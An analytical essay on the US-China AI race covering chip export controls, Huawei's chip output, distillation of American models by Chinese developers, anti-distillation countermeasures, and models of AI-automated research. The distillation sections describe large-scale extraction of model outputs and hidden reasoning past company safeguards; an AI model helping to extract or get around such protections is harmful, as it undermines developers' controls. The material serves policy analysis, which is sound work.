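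Rivals can shorten the capability delay further by learning from the leader. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, close to the 12.6 months given by the earlier lag formula. The measured lead is about six and a half months, and the Institute attributes the difference to distillation. But serving a distilled or stolen model to users also takes chips, so a compute shortage would still limit how widely a Chinese company could deploy it.

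Some companies may lose much more time than the national average. Moonshot, which developed the Kimi models, rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all access to overseas compute, it expects major releases to come a year or more apart instead of six months, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and its lag would keep growing.

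Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model is also late, but another anonymous source attributes the delay so far partly to American developers' safeguards against distillation. The new computing restrictions could delay it further, into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the safeguards to affect updates to existing models first, while the rental rule would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship releases.

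### What Huawei can replace

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the most likely replacement for the lost capacity. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

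The new Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of it between the H100 and the H200, but some favourable comparisons rely on 4-bit arithmetic, which neither Nvidia chip supports.

Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that there will be enough domestic high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Half of the total uses slower memory, and most of the rest uses stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

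Manufacturing defects also reduce output. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate from September 2026 that 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Defects ruin a larger share of big chips, because each one has more area in which a defect can fall. If defects are spread evenly and 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips will. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's previous AI chip would work, and about 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller pieces for this reason.

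Chinese developers rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s abroad, and replacing them would take about 15 data centres like Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI studied satellite images of the Horinger site in November 2026, estimated its power from the cooling equipment and used that to estimate how many chips it could run. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal 81,000 H100s, at a cost of $6.4 billion according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

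Builders began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By comparison, ChinaTalk found that data centres in Johor and nearby Batam that probably have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient, so a Chinese site would get about 40 per cent as much compute from the same power supply. China can partly make up for this by building more power stations.

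Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next systems will link up to 8,192, while Nvidia's usual rack links 72. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive here, but data must pass through shared parts of Huawei's network, which can become congested. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. A successful run would be the best evidence so far that a Chinese developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia.

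### Whether the controls defeat themselves

Supporters of the controls argue that their effect grows over time. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI gets a similar figure for 2027. As AI developers need more compute, a country that cannot increase its supply as quickly falls further behind.

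This effect on capability may be slower than the chip comparison suggests. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as world chip sales have, and China's grows 1.9-fold, the ratio between them grows by about 30 per cent a year. If methods also improve 2.8-fold a year in both countries, China's lag would increase by less than two months each year. Losing rented compute would slow China's compute growth and make its lag increase faster.

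Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese executives, who normally have reason to reassure investors. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company's model training would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Both firms have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other businesses to pay for AI, so smaller developers are probably in a worse position.

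Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. Now the developer's engineers have to find the faults and help fix them, which gives Huawei the kind of feedback that made Nvidia's software so good. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says the controls slow Chinese AI companies but are great news for the country's chipmakers. Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

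However, a high domestic share is weak evidence that China has successfully replaced foreign chips. If it imports almost nothing, Chinese companies will supply nearly all of its new chips even if they make very few. It is also unclear how much of the shift the American controls caused. Washington allows H200 sales to China, but Beijing has in effect blocked them, and Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Relaxing the controls might therefore win back few customers. Critics of the controls could answer that Beijing would care less about self-sufficiency if Washington had never cut off its supply.

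The controls have cost American companies sales. Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in one quarter of 2025, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But its data-centre computing revenue fell by only 1 per cent from the previous quarter and was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. The loss matters even less during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell to other customers what it cannot sell to China, but it would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

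Smuggling is a stronger objection. If smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, enforcement has failed badly, but the controls may still have had an effect. Smugglers bring in far fewer chips than Chinese companies would buy in an open market, and middlemen charge more. The new rental rule could also increase smuggling by making the remaining routes more valuable.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one developer. It judged that China had enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Frontier developers now have far more than that, although they use only some of their chips for final training runs. China could still support one developer on OpenAI's scale, but its leading companies would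 have to give their chips to a competitor, voluntarily or on government orders.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that China already has enough compute for frontier AI, because it makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and its cheap energy lets it connect more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that this count probably includes the simple chips in cars and washing machines, which cannot train AI models. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, so Huang has an interest in persuading Washington that the controls achieve nothing.

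American AI developers have the opposite interest. Controls on China raise their foreign competitors' costs but not their own, which is close to the ideal case in Salop and Scheffman's model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason for wanting controls, arguing that a larger lead over autocracies would let democracies slow down AI development for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, supporters can justify another round of controls whatever the last one achieved.

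Both sides may be right about different periods. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, even if it meets its own targets. But in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but at least twice as much compute as the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. In the pessimistic forecast, which assumes no foreign memory, Huawei would still make about a million in 2028. Two years of production at that rate would exceed all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and by then Chinese developers would also have better methods for using it.

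## How followers learn from the leader

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, but they can read American research, hire people who have worked in American laboratories and train their models on the outputs of American models. If they learn enough this way, the American lead in chips delays them less.

### The measured gap

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged on its Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and found a gap of four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a newer comparison, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. They scored eight points lower on average, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the shorter lag doesn't prove that China was catching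 up, because the two comparisons cover different models and periods.

By November 2026 the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months as chip controls tighten and American developers guard their models better. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The company had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

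Most published lags measure the time since the frontier passed the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the follower still needs to reach the present frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored almost eight points more, which Moonshot would need about six months to gain at the frontier's recent pace of 15 points a year. Both figures are rough, because progress comes in jumps when developers release models, and the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

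Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the average lag, making it about nine months.

Other rankings show almost no gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared it "effectively closed", because Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* relates. That percentage comes from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Top models score around 1,500 there, so the lead was about 40 points. Under Arena's scoring formula, users would then prefer the American model

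1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

of the time. By coincidence, voters also preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini is over four points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index and does much worse on some tests. Votes on everyday questions can therefore hide a difference of several months on harder work.

### Research, staff and proven methods

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested whether each of the main channels helps followers more than leaders, who learn from their rivals too.

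Published research does poorly on this test. DeepSeek has published several methods that save compute, and other Chinese developers use them. Zhipu, for example, adopted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation and memory a model needs, as Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives. But American developers can read the same papers. Ho also notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the most important ideas, including the Transformer and reasoning models. A shortage of chips pushes followers to try risky ideas that save compute, but it also limits how many experiments they can run.

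Researchers also move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while others have left universities for the leaders, which can pay more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, DeepSeek's pay is about half as much. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions have stayed there, but this American advantage may be shrinking, since 80,000 Hours reports that more of China's top graduates now remain in China.

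Followers benefit from learning that something is possible, because they can skip many of the failed ideas that the leader tried. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took a large research effort, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several developers, including DeepSeek, built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

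A follower that copies a method still has to work out the details and train a new model. If training takes three months and the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, that compute nearly doubles during training. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy what works. Ho concludes that copying methods helps followers at best somewhat more than leaders, and not nearly enough to offset a tenfold gap.

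### Cheaper data, open weights and theft

Waiting also makes training data cheaper. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same products more widely months later for much less. A follower that paid a tenth of the original price would get the same training material and could spend the savings on chips.

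This channel passes Ho's test, because a leader that waited for the discount would lose its lead. It could matter a great deal if most progress in methods comes from better data, which Epoch AI thinks is possible. But nobody has published an estimate of how many months it saves followers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's own industry for such data as relatively underdeveloped.

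Open weights also help followers, because a developer with few chips can download a strong model, skip most of the pretraining and use those chips to improve it. Leaders can use these models too. The American start-up Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

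Open-weight models make it very hard to shut anyone out, even if they do nothing to narrow the gap between the leader and its closest rivals. A company that could never afford a large training run can still use an open-weight model that does nearly everything the leader's best model could do four months earlier. This depends on developers continuing to release their best models openly. Baidu began doing so after the success of DeepSeek's R1, but Alibaba and Meta have moved towards keeping their best models closed. Open release also makes it hard to charge for a model, which leaves a company with less money to develop the next one.

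Stealing a model's parameters is the most one-sided way for followers to learn, since the leader gains nothing from it. A thief would immediately match the stolen model, but would need chips to run it and would start falling behind again as soon as the leader finished a better one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal parameters and that AI companies cannot stop them. IFP cites an estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large data centre secure enough to protect a model while it runs. The leaders spend far more than that on compute, so they could afford a few such sites, but protecting every data centre that serves the public would be much harder.

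### What distillation transfers

Distillation doesn't require theft, because the follower needs only the answers of the leader's model (the teacher) to train its own (the student). The follower can also use the teacher to clean its training data or grade the student's work. CNAS considers grading especially useful on difficult tasks that a weak model can't judge.

The technique has become more valuable as developers have turned to reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now devote more than half their computing resources to such methods, up from 5% in early 2024. A model learning by trial and error may need many attempts to find one good solution, but a student model can learn from the finished solution and avoid most of the failures.

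Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Ho compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a large set of competition problems) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). A model's "active parameters" are the ones it uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
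|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's ability in mathematics, but performance dropped quickly in the smaller models. Much of the loss is not visible in MATH scores, because even weak students do well on that benchmark. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the smallest student scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

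Ho finds that distillation required several times less pretraining compute than training without a teacher on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. A saving that varies so much between two tests is a poor guide to general ability, so he looked for broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation can explain at most part of that result. OpenAI's "mini" models also seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, and they keep much of the performance.

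From this evidence, Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. Distilled models often recall facts poorly. A student probably also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve the student.

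Chinese developers evidently think distillation works. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its models, against its terms of service. In September 2026 Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million to Alibaba. Much of this material concerned software engineering. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industry (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

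CNAS argues that so many competent firms would hardly make this effort if it didn't help. That is good evidence of some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. To measure that, a researcher would have to train the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models' strengths don't reveal the size of the benefit either. The models do relatively well at coding and science and worse at abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had learned from American models, but their developers may also have chosen to work on the skills that earn money.

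### How many months distillation saves

According to IFP, distillation lets followers close about half of the 13-month lead that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The fourfold figure follows from the lag formula, in which the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio R. Since ½·ln(R) = ln(√R), halving the lag means reducing the ratio to its square root. A ratio of 16 would have to fall to 4, so distillation would have to make the follower's compute four times as effective. This is within the several-fold range that Ho considers likely.

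The growth rate doesn't affect that step, but it does affect whether distillation recovers half the lead. If a 16-fold gap produces a 13-month lag, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the factor by which learning from the leader would have to multiply the follower's effective compute to explain the measured lag.

| Assumption | Lag from compute alone | Gain that explains the measured lag |
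|---|---|---|
| 16-fold gap, 13-fold growth, measured lag of 6.5 months | 13 months | 4-fold |
| Compute gap of 10-fold | 10.8 months | 2.5-fold |
| Compute gap of 7-fold | 9.1 months | 1.75-fold |
| Effective compute grows 7-fold a year | 17 months | 5.6-fold |
| Effective compute grows 50-fold a year | 8.5 months | 1.9-fold |
| True lag of 8.5 months, allowing for unreleased models | 13 months | 2.6-fold |

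The 50-fold rate uses Ho's best guess that methods improve tenfold a year. MIRI's estimates of 16- to 60-fold already include distillation, so using them here would count its effect twice. They would predict a lag of only six to eight months from compute alone, and distillation would then seem to have little or no effect on the lag.

The size of the compute gap is just as uncertain. Another IFP report uses a tenfold advantage and an eight-month lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a fivefold advantage and a three- to six-month lead, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. With a fivefold gap, the expected lag would be about 7.5 months, so distillation would have to explain much less.

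Chinese developers also learn in other ways, so ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. It also thinks the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates. Together, these corrections are hard to reconcile with IFP's starting point. A true lag of nine months plus more than 6.5 months of help makes over 15 months, but the compute gap is supposed to produce a lag of only 13. Either effective compute grows more slowly than IFP assumes or at least one of the corrections is too large.

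Two other estimates are close to IFP's. The IFP report with the tenfold figure cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. This agreement offers some support, but it isn't strong evidence, because AI companies want governments to act against distillation and several of the numbers may be based on the same few experiments. A range of two- to fivefold for the gain in effective compute seems more justified than a single figure of four.

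On these assumptions, a fourfold gain puts Chinese developers' current models about 6.5 months ahead of what their own compute could have produced. The developers would keep those models if distillation ended, so the full effect on the gap would take at least that long to appear.

### Countermeasures in 2026

American developers tried hard to end distillation in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses to answer. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 per cent.

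These are the companies' own figures, and even a 99 per cent cut might leave a useful amount of data. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the 180 million later messages were of similar length, 1 per cent of them would contain 17 to 45 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion to distil R1. But R1 mostly solved short problems, and tasks that take an AI agent hours use far more tokens. Data without the hidden reasoning should also be less useful, although code keeps much of its value because a developer can test whether it runs.

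Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse. Distillation remains worthwhile for a follower as long as it is cheaper than the compute it replaces. Tighter chip controls make that compute scarcer, which raises the value of distillation but also limits its results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student model's ability depends partly on the compute available to train it. Small students also learn less from a large teacher.

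IFP wants the government to both tighten controls and act on distillation. It thinks tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage above a hundredfold, and that the two policies together might extend the lead to more than two years. The lag formula gives a similar result. At 13-fold annual growth, multiplying the compute gap by ten adds about 11 months. Adding those to today's eight-month lead and the seven months gained from stopping distillation would give a lead of 26 months, more than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. But this estimate assumes that both policies work almost perfectly.

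### Selling access or withholding models

A leader could stop most distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Anthropic's new safeguards may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of revenue, or about $0.9 to $1.2 billion a quarter based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Withholding its best model could cost far more, because customers who want the most capable model might leave.

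The benefit has a limit. Suppose a follower takes 6.5 months to match a model after its release, and would take 13 months from the model's completion without any help. If the leader waits w months before releasing the model, the follower's lag behind the leader's best internal model is

lag = the smaller of (w + 6.5) and 13 months

If the leader holds back a model for two months, the follower lags by 8.5 months. Holding it back for six months increases the lag to 12.5 months. Waiting a year adds little more, since the follower would by then have reached the capability on its own. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if American developers held back their models for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

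One company that withheld its model alone would achieve much less. If a competitor sells a model that is two months behind, followers can distil that one, so the company gains at most about two months over them and loses customers to the competitor. Each American developer therefore has a reason to keep selling, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

A government can restrict all the developers in its country at once. The US government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. IFP nevertheless expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy an equally capable model widely by the end of that year. A developer can also sell a dangerous model only to customers it has vetted, which preserves some of the revenue and makes large-scale distillation easier to detect.

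Withholding access to leading models could eventually make followers more original. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly for fear of American retaliation and partly because he thinks copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. Ho likewise thinks that only a follower's own discoveries could take it past the leader, although catching up first would make that easier. If other Chinese developers lost access to American models, they would have to invest in original research too, though they would probably fall further behind for some time.

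## Whether AI research by AI makes a lead grow

A follower that learns from the leader can stay a steady number of months behind as long as both do research at the same speed. That could change as AI models do more of the research. A better model helps its developer find better methods, which produce an even better model. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. The developer with the most chips can run the most copies of its model to do research.

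Epoch AI raised this possibility in April 2026, when it compared Chinese AI developers with American ones. It thought the leaders' gains from using AI in their research were noticeable at most, but expected them to grow. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### When progress speeds itself up

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

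growth rate of A = δ · W^λ · A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of a developer's methods, which doubles when the same result needs half the compute. W is the amount of research work and δ is a constant. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as researchers use up the easy ones.

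With a constant human staff, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of K chips. Better methods let the same chips run more copies of the model, so the amount of research work is proportional to A·K. In suitable units, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

Progress then accelerates without additional chips or people if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return to research, r = λ/β, exceeds 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7 per cent. If β is 0.6, r is 0.83 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7 per cent, so progress gradually slows.

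Chips affect only the speed of progress in this equation. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips passes through the same levels of efficiency, but with λ at 0.5 it takes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as long. If both start level, the follower needs 3.2 years to reach what the leader reaches in one year, and 6.3 years to reach what the leader reaches in two. Its lag grows from 2.2 years to 4.3, whether or not progress accelerates. The follower still reaches every level eventually, even though the example assumes that it gets no new chips and learns nothing from the leader.

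There is also a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips are used to produce better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think this is clearly already happening inside individual companies. A leader that sells more than its rivals can gain from both loops.

### What past research says about the returns

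One way to estimate r is to divide the logarithm of past growth in efficiency by the logarithm of past growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading developers about 2.4-fold. That gives ln(2.5)/ln(2.4), or roughly 1.07 with the unrounded figures, which is barely above the threshold. Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates from several fields.

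| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the historical record does not settle whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

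Tadepalli also objects that the simple equation lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. A developer that improves only capability has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

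Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs humans. His central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his 200,000 simulations, and in another 37 per cent only the efficiency condition failed. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.3 months he used, but faster doubling of the time horizon does not improve efficiency, which is the likelier obstacle.

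Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's score by one point takes methods that are about 15 per cent more efficient. They estimate the historical return to research at about 1, so the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The evidence so far falls short of that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point, compounded, and reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect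 the gain per point to increase, because recent models help with far more of the research than early ones did.

### Experiments as a brake

A developer with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If it cannot run more experiments, the extra researchers may achieve little.

How little depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ. It measures how readily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a developer that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research work as

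W = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is now the compute available for experiments, L is labour by humans and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The next table shows what happens to research work if labour increases while compute stays fixed, with both starting at 1 and γ at one half.

| Elasticity σ | Research work with 10 times the labour | Research work with 100 times the labour |
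|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour alone can increase research output only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, output never quite doubles, however much labour is added. Software alone could therefore produce explosive progress only if ideas became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant human staff could produce explosive progress too.

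Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used far more of it per employee. Comparing these two trends in yearly data from the four companies gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. At that value, labour is a good substitute for compute.

But the models also grew, so a realistic test of a new method needed more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they measured by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers contributes nothing unless the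 number of experiments also increases.

The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Good researchers can choose experiments more carefully and predict from small runs how a method will work in a large one. A large AI workforce could get much more out of the same chips if those predictions are reliable, but not if methods often behave differently at full scale.

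The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right, because there are only 27 observations and no company publishes how much compute it uses for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. If the true proportion was constant but not a third, the error would not matter, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, which shows how uncertain the proportion was.

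Later work has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies ask their research managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for experiments, so his figure of 49 per cent would be lower if compute were a serious bottleneck.

A strong bottleneck would reduce the advantage of having a better model, but the leader's extra chips could still matter, depending on the size of the experiments. A leader with ten times a rival's research compute can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. If it also trains models ten times as large, it can run no more frontier-scale experiments than the rival. It may still learn more from each, because some methods show their value only in large runs.

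AI might also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the run needs about half as much compute as before, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Such savings would widen a lead for a while, but followers could close the gap once they found them too.

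### What investigators found inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

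The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. By those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

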